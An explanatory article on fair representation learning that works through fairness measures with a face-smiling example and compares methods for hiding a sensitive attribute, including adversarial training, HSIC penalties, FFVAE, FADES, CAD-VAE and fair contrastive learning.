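# Fairness and accuracy in representations that hide sensitive attributes, and whether weak supervision can match full supervision

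## What does it mean for a representation to hide a sensitive attribute?

Fair representation learning aims to remove information about a sensitive attribute A, such as sex or age, from data before anyone uses the data to make predictions. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns an input X, such as a photograph or a bank record, into a vector of numbers Z, called the representation. Later models use Z instead of X. The goal is for Z to keep the information those models need without revealing A.

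In the example used for most of what follows, an encoder turns a photograph of a face into a representation Z. A much smaller model, the downstream classifier, uses Z to predict whether the person is smiling. The target label Y is the true answer and Ŷ is the prediction, with 1 for smiling and 0 for not smiling. The sensitive attribute A is sex, with 1 for women and 0 for men, and it should not influence the prediction.

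Deleting a sensitive attribute from the data usually does not hide it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject this approach, called "fairness through unawareness", because other features usually predict the missing attribute. A bank record with no column for sex, for example, can still reveal it through the other columns. Photographs have no such column to delete, and blurring faces is not enough. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, point out that ties and dresses still reveal sex, and that blurring people removes information many tasks need. A smile, for example, can't be detected in a blurred face. The encoder therefore has to learn what to leave out, and its developers need a way to check whether it has.

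### Measuring the gap between two groups

A test set of 200 photographs, with counts invented for the purpose, is enough to compute the usual measures.

| Group | Photographs | Classifier predicts "smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Women who smile | 60 | 48 |
| Women who do not smile | 40 | 8 |
| Men who smile | 40 | 24 |
| Men who do not smile | 60 | 6 |

The classifier is right on 158 of the 200 photographs, an accuracy of 79 per cent. Demographic parity holds when women and men receive positive predictions at the same rate, and the demographic parity gap is the distance from that state:

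ΔDP = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) |

Here 56 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men get the prediction "smiling", so ΔDP is 0.26. The formula doesn't use Y, so ΔDP can be computed without the true labels, but it doesn't account for whether the predictions are correct.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two measures that do use Y. Equal opportunity holds when the classifier finds the true positives equally often in both groups. Their motivating case is a loan: people who would pay it back should have the same chance of getting it, whichever group they belong to. The gap is

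| P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) |

In the table the true positive rate is 48/60 = 0.80 for women and 24/40 = 0.60 for men, a gap of 0.20. Equalized odds is stricter and adds the same demand for people whose true label is 0. The false positive rate is 8/40 = 0.20 for women and 6/60 = 0.10 for men, a gap of 0.10. The equalized odds gap is the average of the two differences:

½ ( | TPR₁ − TPR₀ | + | FPR₁ − FPR₀ | ) = ½ (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15

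Papers use different conventions, so comparisons of their numbers can easily be off by a factor of two. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) adds the two differences instead of averaging them, which would give 0.30 for the same classifier. It also treats Y = 0 as the favourable outcome, so its equal opportunity gap would be the 0.10 difference in false positive rates, not the 0.20 difference in true positive rates.

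The choice of measure matters because 60 per cent of the women in the table smile but only 40 per cent of the men do, a base-rate gap of 0.20. A perfect classifier (Ŷ = Y) would have an equalized odds gap of zero and a ΔDP of 0.20. Hardt and colleagues' main objection to demographic parity is that it rules out this ideal predictor. Their other objection, which goes back to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, is that a very bad classifier can satisfy it. Suppose the classifier predicted "smiling" for 40 women who do smile and for 40 men who do not. ΔDP would be zero, but the true positive rate would be 0.67 for women and zero for men, giving an equalized odds gap of 0.67. Something like this can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few examples of one group.

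Equalized odds also has a weakness, because it treats the target labels Y as correct. Dehdashtian and colleagues describe work by Chen and Joo, who found that annotators had introduced significant gender biases into the labels of face datasets, especially labels of facial expressions. If annotators mark a woman's neutral face as smiling more readily than a man's, then part of the base-rate gap in the table comes from the annotators, and a classifier can reach an equalized odds gap of zero by reproducing their bias. Which measure is better therefore depends on how far one trusts the target labels.

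### Why independence gives parity to every classifier

These measures apply to one classifier at a time. Working on the representation is attractive because a property of Z can establish fairness for every classifier that uses Z.

Suppose Z has the same distribution for women as for men, that is, Z is independent of A. Take any downstream classifier g, a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each possible Z. The share of each group that gets a positive prediction is the average of g over that group's representations. Because the two groups' representations have the same distribution, these averages are equal, and ΔDP is zero. This holds for any g, whether it is a linear model or a huge network, and even if its author is careless about fairness or actively hostile to it.

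Suppose Z takes only three values, with 50 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men assigned the first, 30 per cent of each the second and 20 per cent of each the third. A classifier that predicts "smiling" for the first and third values does so for 70 per cent of both groups. Any other classifier that uses only Z also predicts "smiling" equally often for women and men.

Real encoders reach independence only approximately, but approximate independence still limits ΔDP. Madras and colleagues use the statistical distance between the two groups' representations, which is the largest difference in positive rates that any yes-or-no function of Z can produce. Since g is such a function, its ΔDP cannot exceed that distance. If the toy shares shift to 60, 30 and 10 per cent for women and stay at 50, 30 and 20 for men, the distance is 0.10, so no classifier on this Z can have a ΔDP above 0.10.

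The same distance determines how well anyone could guess a person's sex from Z. With equally many women and men, the best rule (guess "woman" on the first value and "man" otherwise) is right 55 per cent of the time, and in general its success rate is one half plus half the distance. Leakage, meaning information about the sensitive attribute that a classifier can still recover from the representation, therefore puts a ceiling on unfairness, but only if it is measured with the best possible classifier. Madras and colleagues warn that someone who tests Z with a weak classifier will underestimate the unfairness that others could extract from it. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* proves a related bound that replaces the distance with mutual information, the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about A.

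Independence between the representation and the sensitive attribute appeals most to someone who releases a representation without knowing what others will do with it. Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who sells representations to a prediction vendor. The owner might face two kinds of vendor: an indifferent one, who wants accuracy and ignores fairness, and an adversarial one, who sets out to discriminate. Independence protects against both, even on tasks that nobody anticipated when the encoder was trained. If an owner releases face vectors for smile detection and a customer uses them to predict something else, predictions made from those vectors will still satisfy parity.

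The guarantee covers only classifiers that use Z alone. A vendor who joins Z to a list of first names can recover sex from the names. The guarantee also ensures parity but not that Z will be useful for the new task. To test its usefulness, researchers freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called an audit classifier, on its output. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, do this on data held out from the encoder's training and measure the classifier's accuracy and ΔDP.

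### Equalized odds and the price of hiding

Making Z independent of A does not guarantee equalized odds, and in the smile example the two conflict. A group's positive rate is its base rate times its true positive rate (TPR), plus one minus its base rate times its false positive rate (FPR). That is 0.6 × TPR + 0.4 × FPR for women and 0.4 × TPR + 0.6 × FPR for men. If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, as equalized odds requires, their positive rates differ by 0.2 × (TPR − FPR). Independence requires that difference to be zero, so TPR must equal FPR, and the classifier predicts "smiling" as often for people who are not smiling as for people who are. When base rates differ, a classifier on a fully independent Z therefore either has unequal error rates across groups or makes predictions unrelated to the true label.

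For equalized odds, the representations of smiling women should have the same distribution as those of smiling men, and likewise for people who are not smiling. In symbols, Z should be independent of A given Y. The averaging argument then applies within each class, so every classifier g has equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates for women and men. Hardt and colleagues similarly state that if a one-dimensional score satisfies equalized odds, so does any predictor derived from that score alone.

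Whoever trains the encoder under this condition must have Y, and the guarantee holds only for that Y. A representation that equalizes the odds for smiling may not equalize them for a customer who wants to predict baldness. The condition also hides less than parity does, because Z may still reveal whatever Y reveals about sex. Of the 100 smiling people in the table, 60 are women, so anyone who can tell from Z that a person is smiling can guess "woman" and be right 60 per cent of the time.

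Hiding a sensitive attribute tends to reduce accuracy, because the attribute often correlates with the target and removing it also removes some useful signal. When base rates differ between groups, exact demographic parity requires giving up some accuracy, whatever the model. Researchers therefore usually train many models with different weights on fairness and compare their accuracy and disparity. One model dominates another when it does at least as well on both measures and strictly better on one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. For example, a smile classifier with 79 per cent accuracy and a demographic parity gap (ΔDP) of 0.26 can share the front with one at 74 per cent and 0.05, but one at 73 per cent and 0.10 cannot be on it, because the second model is better on both measures.

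### The variational autoencoder and the first fair representations

Many of the methods in this field start from the variational autoencoder, a model that learns representations without any target label. An ordinary autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, a network that tries to rebuild X from Z. In the variational version the encoder outputs a distribution q(z|x) for each input, normally a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for every coordinate, and the decoder works from a random draw out of it. Training maximizes

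E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

where the average runs over draws of z from q(z|x). The first term is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder can recover the photograph from z. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it compares the encoder's output with a fixed prior p(z), usually the standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single coordinate with mean μ and variance σ² it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder returned the prior for every photograph, the penalty would be zero and Z would carry no information at all. A coordinate with mean 2 and variance 1 costs 2 units. So the KL term acts as a charge on information, and the encoder stores only what helps reconstruction enough to pay for it.

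This objective has no fairness term. Reconstructing a face accurately requires information about the person's sex, so a plain variational autoencoder will keep it. Researchers adapt the autoencoder to hide attributes by changing the objective's two terms. Creager and colleagues describe a common change, made by Irina Higgins and colleagues, who multiplied the KL term by a factor β and argued that a β above 1 pushes each coordinate of Z towards representing a separate factor of variation. If sex ended up in its own coordinate, one could hide it by dropping that coordinate.

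The idea of learning a fair representation is a little older than its use with this model. In 2011, Dwork and colleagues proposed that an impartial party map people to intermediate representations, from which vendors would build their classifiers. Their scheme required a given measure of similarity between people and could not map anyone outside the original data. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) turned this mapping into a learning problem. It assigns each person probabilistically to a set of prototypes, trained so that members of the protected group and everyone else are equally likely to be assigned to each one. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) replaces the prototypes with an unconstrained vector and trains a second network to predict the sensitive variable from it, while the encoder learns to make that prediction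 fail. The same method also erased surnames from pictures of faces. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) gives the decoder A as a separate input, so that Z does not need to encode it, and penalizes any remaining difference between the groups. It also uses Y in training, because when A and Y correlate, a model that learns to remove A without using Y may also remove most of what predicts Y.

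### Full and weak supervision

All three of these early methods use full supervision, meaning that every training example has a label for the sensitive attribute A. Weak supervision is any setting in which the method gets less than that. With pair supervision, the method knows that two photographs share some factor, such as the sex of the person shown, but not which value they share. With partial labels, only a fraction of the photographs have a label for A. The method may also have only another model's guesses at A. The distinction concerns only A, so a method can have a target label for every photograph and still be weakly supervised.

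This matters in practice because sensitive labels are often missing, and collecting them can be expensive or legally awkward. Dehdashtian and colleagues observe that image datasets, unlike tables of census or court records, usually lack explicit labels for sensitive attributes. Where labels exist, they usually record what annotators perceived in the image rather than what the people pictured reported about themselves, so even full supervision on photographs is mostly based on appearance.

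The law adds obstacles that vary with the attribute and the place. In the United States, a lender may not ask credit applicants about their race, color, religion, national origin or sex unless another rule requires the information or an exception applies, such as a lender's self-test, according to the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* guidance from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator. The government revised the underlying regulation, effective 21 July 2026, but the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, does not include the restriction on asking about sex among the three major changes it describes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

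European law restricts "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age as such. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows more organisations to use such data against bias. Previously, the AI Act gave a specific legal basis for this only to providers of high-risk AI systems. It now also covers organisations that deploy those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems. The permission remains exceptional and applies only where strictly necessary. The first condition, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A developer who wants an ethnicity label on every training photograph would therefore have to show why fewer labels, or none, could not achieve the same correction.

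## How do methods remove an attribute when every training example is labelled with it?

When every training photograph carries a label for A, a developer can measure during training how much Z depends on A and penalize the encoder for it. Most methods minimize a loss of the form

L_task + λ · Dep(Z, A)

L_task is low when Z works well for the task, such as predicting a smile or rebuilding the photograph. Dep(Z, A) measures the dependence between the representation and sex, and the weight λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. At λ = 0 the loss does not penalise leakage. At a very large λ the loss is lowest when every photograph gets the same vector, which hides sex perfectly but is useless. Methods differ mainly in how they measure Dep. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) points out that measuring it with a network that predicts A gives adversarial training,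 while measuring it with a kernel statistic called HSIC gives FairHSIC.

### Training against an adversary

Computing the dependence between a label and a vector of several hundred numbers is hard. Adversarial methods estimate it with a second network, the adversary, which predicts A from Z. Training repeats three steps:

1. The encoder turns a batch of photographs into representations.
2. The adversary updates its weights to predict sex from them more accurately, while the encoder stays fixed.
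3. The encoder and the downstream classifier update their weights to predict the smile more accurately and to make the adversary's predictions worse.

With f for the encoder, g for the classifier and h for the adversary, the objective is

min over f, g · max over h: E[ L_C(g(f(X)), Y) − γ · L_A(h(f(X)), A) ]

Both losses are usually cross-entropies, which are high when a network gives the true label a low probability, and γ has the same role as λ. Madras and colleagues add a reconstruction loss, which keeps Z useful for other tasks, and choose an adversary's loss that matches the fairness measure. This loss compares women with men overall for demographic parity, and separately among people who smile and people who don't for equalized odds.

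Many implementations combine the two updates with a gradient reversal layer, which passes Z to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient sent back to the encoder. A single pass then trains the adversary to predict the sensitive attribute and the encoder to make that prediction harder. *Stride-Net* (2026), a method for diagnosing disease from chest X-rays, trains its adversary this way.

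With equally many women and men, the best possible adversary has an average cross-entropy of ln 2 − I(Z; A), where I(Z; A) is the mutual information between the representation and sex, and ln 2, about 0.693, is the loss from pure guessing. The earlier toy representation with three values, on which a classifier can have a ΔDP of up to 0.10, has a mutual information of 0.011, so the best adversary reaches a loss of 0.682. A disparity of ten percentage points can therefore correspond to an adversary that barely beats guessing, and training noise can easily hide a difference in loss that small. A weak adversary misses even more leakage, as in any leakage test.

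Rewarding the encoder for the adversary's mistakes has a flaw. If the adversary is wrong about every photograph, Z still reveals sex completely, since anyone can reverse the guesses. Some methods therefore reward the encoder when the adversary is uncertain, meaning its output has high entropy (close to 50:50). *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) uses this approach and tests it on tasks including smile detection.

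The gain on real images can be modest. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on CelebA, about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. An ordinary classifier for the label "attractive" had an accuracy of 79.6 per cent and an equalized odds gap of 0.278 between women and men. Gradient reversal reduced the gap only to 0.249 and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Madras and colleagues had already listed finding the right adversarial loss as an open problem, and suggested that solving it could make training more stable.

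### Penalizing statistical dependence

A second family writes down a formula for the dependence and minimizes that. One formula starts from mutual information. Because the encoder computes Z from the photograph alone,

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A)

I(Z; X) is the information Z carries about the photograph X, and I(Z; X | A) is what Z adds for someone who already knows the person's sex, A. The difference, I(Z; A), is what Z reveals about sex. These quantities can't be computed exactly for photographs, but a variational autoencoder gives a bound on each. Its KL term, averaged over photographs, is an upper bound on I(Z; X). A decoder that receives both A and Z gives a lower bound on I(Z; X | A), since the better it reconstructs the photograph, the more information Z must be adding. The KL term minus the decoder's log-likelihood is therefore an upper bound on I(Z; A), up to a constant the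 encoder cannot change. Minimizing this bound reduces leakage without adversarial training, but when the bound is loose, it also penalizes harmless information.

*Max-Sliced Mutual Information* (2023) simplifies the estimate by projecting both variables onto a few dimensions, chosen to make the projections depend on each other as much as possible. The paper applies it to US census tracts, where Y is the share of children in poverty and A is the share of women. It measures dependence by maximal correlation, the highest correlation between any function of one variable and any function of the other. Without a penalty, Z had a maximal correlation of 0.949 with Y and 0.795 with A. With a penalty based on six-dimensional projections, these became 0.957 and 0.026, as medians over ten runs. Z can only score this well on both measures if child poverty and the share of women are at most weakly related.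 A similar result would be harder to get in the smile example, where the base-rate gap is 0.20.

Kernel methods measure dependence from the similarities between examples. The most common is the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021) credits to Arthur Gretton and colleagues. For a batch of n photographs, an n × n table K records how similar each pair's representations are, and a second table L records how similar each pair's values of A are. HSIC subtracts the row and column averages from both tables, multiplies the tables entry by entry, sums the products and divides by (n − 1)². The result is large when photographs with similar representations tend to show people of the same sex.

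The similarity function, or kernel, determines which kinds of dependence HSIC can detect. With linear kernels, HSIC reduces to squared covariances between Z and A, so it detects only differences in the average of Z between groups. Suppose Z is a single number that is −1 or 1 with equal probability for women and always 0 for men. Both averages are 0, so linear HSIC is also 0, but a classifier can identify every man by checking whether Z equals 0. With Gaussian kernels, under which similarity falls smoothly with distance, HSIC is positive in this case because it is zero only if Z and A are independent.

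The weight on HSIC works like λ. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) defines the loss as the sum of prediction error, a smoothness penalty, and η times the HSIC between the predictions and A. A developer can also apply HSIC to only part of the data. *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* (2018) minimizes HSIC only among examples with Y = 1, which targets equal opportunity. Its method represents each image as an altered version of that image and rewards dependence between A and what the alteration removed.

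HSIC also has drawbacks. With a Gaussian kernel, 50,000 examples require tables with 2.5 billion entries each. Small batches or other shortcuts make this feasible, but *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) notes that each shortcut is an approximation that someone has to tune. The same paper objects that the dependence penalty is not necessarily the parity criterion the developer cares about. The kernel used in practice can also differ from the one analysed in theory. *FairSplit* (2026), which divides a classifier's embedding space, uses a Gaussian kernel on the embeddings in its experiments but linear kernels in its theoretical analysis. Its theorems therefore concern covariance, which can be zero even when there is leakage of the kind in the −1, 0, 1 example.

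### The Flexibly Fair VAE

All these penalties require the developer to choose the sensitive attribute before training. Someone who later needs to hide age instead of sex must train a new encoder. The Flexibly Fair VAE (FFVAE) of Creager and colleagues avoids retraining by keeping the sensitive information in known coordinates, which a user can delete.

The encoder splits the representation into two parts, z and b. The part b has one coordinate b_j for each sensitive attribute a_j, and z holds everything else. For each photograph the encoder draws z from a Gaussian distribution, as in an ordinary variational autoencoder, but b is a fixed output with no randomness. Training maximizes

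E[ log p(x | z, b) + α log p(a | b) ] − γ KL( q(z, b) ‖ q(z) ∏ⱼ q(bⱼ) ) − KL( q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b) )

The reconstruction term, log p(x | z, b), rewards the model for rebuilding the photograph from z and b together. The last KL term penalizes the information they carry, using a Gaussian prior for z and a uniform prior for b.

The predictiveness term, log p(a | b), ties each coordinate to its attribute. A sigmoid function turns b_j into a probability, so a value of 2 in the coordinate for sex means an 88 per cent chance that the person is a woman. If she is, the photograph contributes ln 0.88 = −0.13 to the objective. If b_j were −2 instead, it would contribute −2.13. The weight α sets how much this term counts. Because there is no network between b_j and the prediction, b_j itself has to encode the information about sex as a single number.

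The disentanglement term, weighted by γ, penalizes total correlation. This measures how far the joint distribution of z and the coordinates of b, taken over the whole dataset, is from what it would be if z and each b_j were independent. It is zero only when z contains no information about b and the coordinates of b contain no information about one another. Coordinates within z may depend on each other freely, since they don't need to be removed individually.

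The method needs both weights. With α = 0, the model still separates factors to some degree but doesn't assign sex to a particular coordinate. With γ = 0, the assigned coordinate predicts sex, but z may also hold the same information. Creager and colleagues tested different weights on synthetic images of simple shapes in which the shape correlated with its horizontal position. Raising α made the shape easier to predict from its own coordinate and harder to predict from the rest of the representation. Training was unstable when γ was large and α was small, and the separation was best with γ well below α.

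Calculating total correlation directly would require the distribution of z and b over the entire dataset. FFVAE instead estimates it with a discriminator, a classifier that separates real codes from fake ones. Real codes come straight from the encoder. Fake codes are made by shuffling each part separately across the batch, so that one photograph's z is paired with another's b. Suppose every smiling face in a batch belongs to a woman. Shuffling creates smiling codes with a man's value of b, and the discriminator can learn that these are fake. If it gives the real codes an 80 per cent chance of being real, its estimate of total correlation is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If it does no better than chance, the estimate is zero. The encoder trains to reduce this estimate while the discriminator trains to tell real codes from fake. FFVAE is therefore adversarial too, but its adversary detects dependence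 between the parts of the code and never predicts A. On CelebA the discriminator did not scale well, so Creager and colleagues replaced it with a statistical estimate computed from each batch.

To hide attribute i, the user deletes b_i or replaces it with random noise, then trains a classifier on what remains. Deleting several coordinates hides combinations of attributes. For CelebA, Creager and colleagues trained on the labels "male", "chubby" and "eyeglasses" and used the resulting representations for three groups and for twelve subgroups defined by pairs of these labels. FFVAE needs A for every training example but not when it is in use, because the encoder takes only the photograph as input. It is a natural supervised standard for methods that learn from less, such as GroupVAE, which trains on pairs.

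In the CelebA experiment, classifiers trained on the mean of each photograph's distribution for z, instead of a random draw from it, were more accurate but had a much worse ΔDP. Some of the fairness therefore came from noise that blurred the sensitive information, and the method gives less protection when users can read the means.

### When the target and the attribute overlap

FFVAE trains b to predict A and z to be independent of b, but its users want z to predict Y. These aims conflict whenever Y and A are correlated. Suppose b determines sex exactly and z determines smiling exactly. If 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men smile, z and b can't be independent, because knowing z changes the probability of b. *FADES* (Jang and Wang, 2024) makes this argument against strict separation in general, and adds that a single feature can be evidence about both A and Y. A moustache, for example,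 is evidence about sex and about whether annotators labelled a face attractive. FFVAE's loss rewards b for predicting A but doesn't include Y, so shared evidence tends to go into b and is lost when b is deleted.

Park, Hwang and colleagues measured how much useful information FFVAE loses on CelebA in *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment* (2021). With sex as the sensitive attribute, the part of the representation meant for deletion (b) predicted attractiveness with 67.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.2 per cent for the part meant for use. The part meant for use also predicted sex with 69.1 per cent accuracy, so it had lost useful information and still revealed the sensitive attribute. These figures probably overstate the problem for the original design, because Park and colleagues gave both parts the same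 number of coordinates, whereas Creager and colleagues allowed b only one per attribute. With thirty coordinates, b has far more room for information about attractiveness.

Their own model, FD-VAE, adds a third part, the mutual part, for information that Y and A share. Classifiers train the target part to predict Y and the protected part to predict A, while adversaries remove A from the target part and Y from the protected part. The shared information can then remain only in the mutual part, where the reconstruction loss preserves it. For the final prediction, the user deletes the protected part, passes the mutual part through one more layer trained against a sex classifier, and adds the output to the target part.

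In an ablation on the attractiveness task, the target part alone gave 60.3 per cent accuracy and an equalized odds gap of 0.021. Adding the mutual part unfiltered raised accuracy to 67.1 per cent and the gap to 0.208. Adding it with the filter gave 64.1 per cent and 0.049, compared with 62.2 per cent and 0.166 for FFVAE. The shared space does not remove the conflict between accuracy and fairness, but it keeps the information relevant to both the target and the sensitive attribute in one place, where a developer can decide how much of it to let through.

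### FADES and CAD-VAE

FADES also has a shared space, z_R, alongside a target part z_Y, a sensitive part z_A and a part for irrelevant detail such as the background. It asks for independence only after taking z_R into account: given z_R, the prediction of Y should reveal nothing more about A. Jang and Wang measure violations by conditional mutual information,

I(Ŷ; A | z_R) = H(Ŷ | z_R) − H(Ŷ | A, z_R)

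where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To estimate it, the method fixes one photograph's z_R and combines it with the z_Y of every photograph in the batch, averaging the predicted probability of a smile. It then repeats the average over women only and over men only. If women's z_Y give an average of 0.6 and men's give 0.4, z_Y still carries information about sex, and the loss pushes the two averages together.

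An encoder could defeat this by putting all the information into z_R, leaving nothing in z_Y and z_A to be dependent. FADES therefore adds a term, weighted by β, that rewards uncertainty about both Y and A when only z_R is known. Jang and Wang tested this on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs labelled with age, sex and ethnicity. Accuracy and fairness both improved as β was lowered toward 0.5. Fairness was worse above 0.5, probably because too strong a penalty forces shared information back into z_Y and z_A. The other two weights set the strength of the conditional penalty and of the total correlation penalty.

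FADES gives the downstream classifier only z_Y, so it does not use the shared information to predict Y, whereas FD-VAE partly does. The shared space makes the training goals compatible. On CelebA, with smiling as the target and sex as the attribute, Jang and Wang report an accuracy of 91.8 per cent for FADES and 89.1 per cent for FFVAE. FADES was fairer by equalized odds, with a gap of 0.032 against 0.075, but less fair by demographic parity, with a ΔDP of 0.125 against 0.071. One would expect this split when base rates differ, and also because Jang and Wang chose every method's settings for the best equalized odds.

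*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, preprint) keeps the four parts of FADES and changes the losses. It trains two opponent classifiers, one to predict A from z_Y and the other to predict Y from z_A, and then trains the encoder to make both as uncertain as possible. A separate loss trains z_R so that predictions of A and Y from z_R alone are uncertain overall but certain within each true class. On CelebA, accuracy rose as the weight on the opponents' uncertainty increased to 5 and fell after that, while the equalized odds gap kept shrinking. Increasing the weight on the z_R loss had the same effect, except that accuracy peaked at a weight of 60.

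Ma and colleagues describe this as directly minimizing conditional mutual information, but their derivation has a gap. They need to lower −H(Ŷ | z_A, z_R) but instead lower −H(Ŷ | z_A), which is only a lower bound on it, so the quantity they need to lower may not fall. The substitution also drops z_R from this part of the loss, so the encoder learns to make z_Y uninformative about sex whatever z_R contains. In practice this is close to adversarial training with an entropy reward.

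The main comparison covers FFVAE, FADES and four other earlier methods. GVAE uses adversaries to limit leakage between parts, ODVAE gives the parts orthogonal priors, and FairDisCo and FairFactorVAE make the whole representation independent of A. All use the same kind of image network (ResNet-18) and 512 coordinates. Ma and colleagues tuned each method for equalized odds, trained a small classifier on the part meant for the target, and ran each experiment five times where the dataset had no fixed split. They define the equalized odds gap as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, so their gap is never smaller than the average of the two differences. The table gives the results for smiling and sex on CelebA, with the row for the published paper taken from Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *CAD-VAE*.

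| Method | Accuracy (%) | Equalized odds gap | ΔDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-VAE, published 2026 | 93.9 | 0.021 | 0.065 |
| CAD-VAE, preprint 2025 | 92.3 | 0.021 | 0.112 |
| GVAE | 91.9 | 0.047 | 0.131 |
| FADES | 91.8 | 0.034 | 0.135 |
| FairFactorVAE | 91.4 | 0.055 | 0.136 |
| FFVAE | 89.2 | 0.076 | 0.072 |
| ODVAE | 88.6 | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| FairDisCo | 83.9 | 0.074 | 0.051 |

In the published version, CAD-VAE has the highest accuracy and the smallest equalized odds gap. Only FairDisCo has a lower ΔDP, but its accuracy is ten points lower. CAD-VAE also did best under heavy bias. On handwritten digits where 95 per cent of the training images of each digit share a colour, it was right 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for the next best method, FairFactorVAE.

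The size of CAD-VAE's lead over FADES needs independent replication. Between preprint and publication, CAD-VAE's accuracy rose on all four datasets in the main table and its ΔDP fell on three, yet its equalized odds gap stayed the same to three decimals on all four. The other methods' rows did not change. In the milder digit experiment, the two fairness gaps given for FairDisCo (0.129 and 0.136) and for FairFactorVAE (0.096 and 0.128) are identical to those Jang and Wang reported for the same methods on Adult, a table of income records. Identical results on coloured digits and on incomes are very unlikely to arise by chance, so a copying error is the more likely explanation. The two groups' CelebA figures for FFVAE agree closely, however, and its weaker equalized odds there look solid.

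A-CMI, a method by Funke and colleagues that *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) uses as a baseline, allows for correlated attributes without a shared space by conditioning on the labels. Two discriminators train the codes to be independent among examples with the same value of an attribute, so the codes can still correlate overall. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) keeps the simpler two-way split. It trains a disease representation alongside a demographic one that learns to predict age, sex and ethnicity, decorrelates the two, and uses only the disease representation for diagnosis. All these methods require A for every training example. CAD-VAE, FADES and FD-VAE also require Y, but FFVAE does not.

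### Changing which examples the encoder pushes apart

Contrastive learning trains an encoder by comparing each photograph in a batch, called the anchor, with others. The loss pulls some photographs (the positives) closer to the anchor in the representation space and pushes others (the negatives) away. In supervised contrastive learning, or SupCon, the positives share the anchor's target label and the negatives do not. If the target label is smiling and most smiling faces in the data belong to women, an encoder can lower this loss by recording sex, because sex helps separate smiling faces from the rest.

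The 2022 paper by Park and colleagues removes that incentive with a fair supervised contrastive loss, FSCL. The positives stay the same, but the negatives are now only photographs with a different target label and the same sensitive attribute. For anchor i the loss is

− (1/|P|) Σ_p log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p / τ) / Σ_n exp(zᵢ·z_n / τ) ]

where p runs over the positives P, n over the restricted negatives, and the temperature τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

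If the anchor is a smiling woman, an encoder that ignores sex might give her a similarity of 0.5 with any other smiling face and 0.1 with any neutral one. If the encoder starts recording sex, her similarity with women rises by 0.1 and her similarity with men falls by 0.1. Under SupCon, with another smiling woman as the positive and a neutral man as the only negative, this cuts the loss from 0.018 to 0.002, so training encourages the encoder to record sex. Under FSCL, the negative must be a neutral woman. If the positive is a smiling woman, both similarities rise by 0.1 and the loss stays at −4. If the positive is a smiling man, his similarity falls to 0.4, the neutral woman's rises to 0.2, and the loss rises from −4 to −2. Recording sex therefore never lowers the FSCL loss and sometimes raises it. Because FSCL draws smiling women and smiling men together, it works towards equalized odds rather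 than demographic parity.

A second version, FSCL+, deals with unequal group sizes. In the ordinary loss, a large group, such as women labelled attractive in CelebA, supplies most of the anchors and positives, so its members form a tighter cluster and the classifier classifies them more accurately. FSCL+ first averages the loss within each combination of target and attribute, so that every group counts equally.

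On the attractiveness task, averaged over three runs, SupCon had an accuracy of 80.5 per cent and an equalized odds gap of 0.305, wider than the ordinary classifier's 0.278. FSCL reduced the gap to 0.115 and FSCL+ to 0.065, both with an accuracy of 79.1 per cent. Adding gradient reversal to FSCL+ widened the gap to 0.090. With age as the sensitive attribute, FSCL+ reduced the gap by less, from the ordinary classifier's 0.168 to 0.124.

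The same experiments gave FD-VAE 76.9 per cent accuracy and a gap of 0.151, whereas its own paper reported 64.1 per cent and 0.049 a year earlier. The two papers share a first author, a dataset and a task but use different set-ups, so figures from different papers are a poor guide to small differences between methods.

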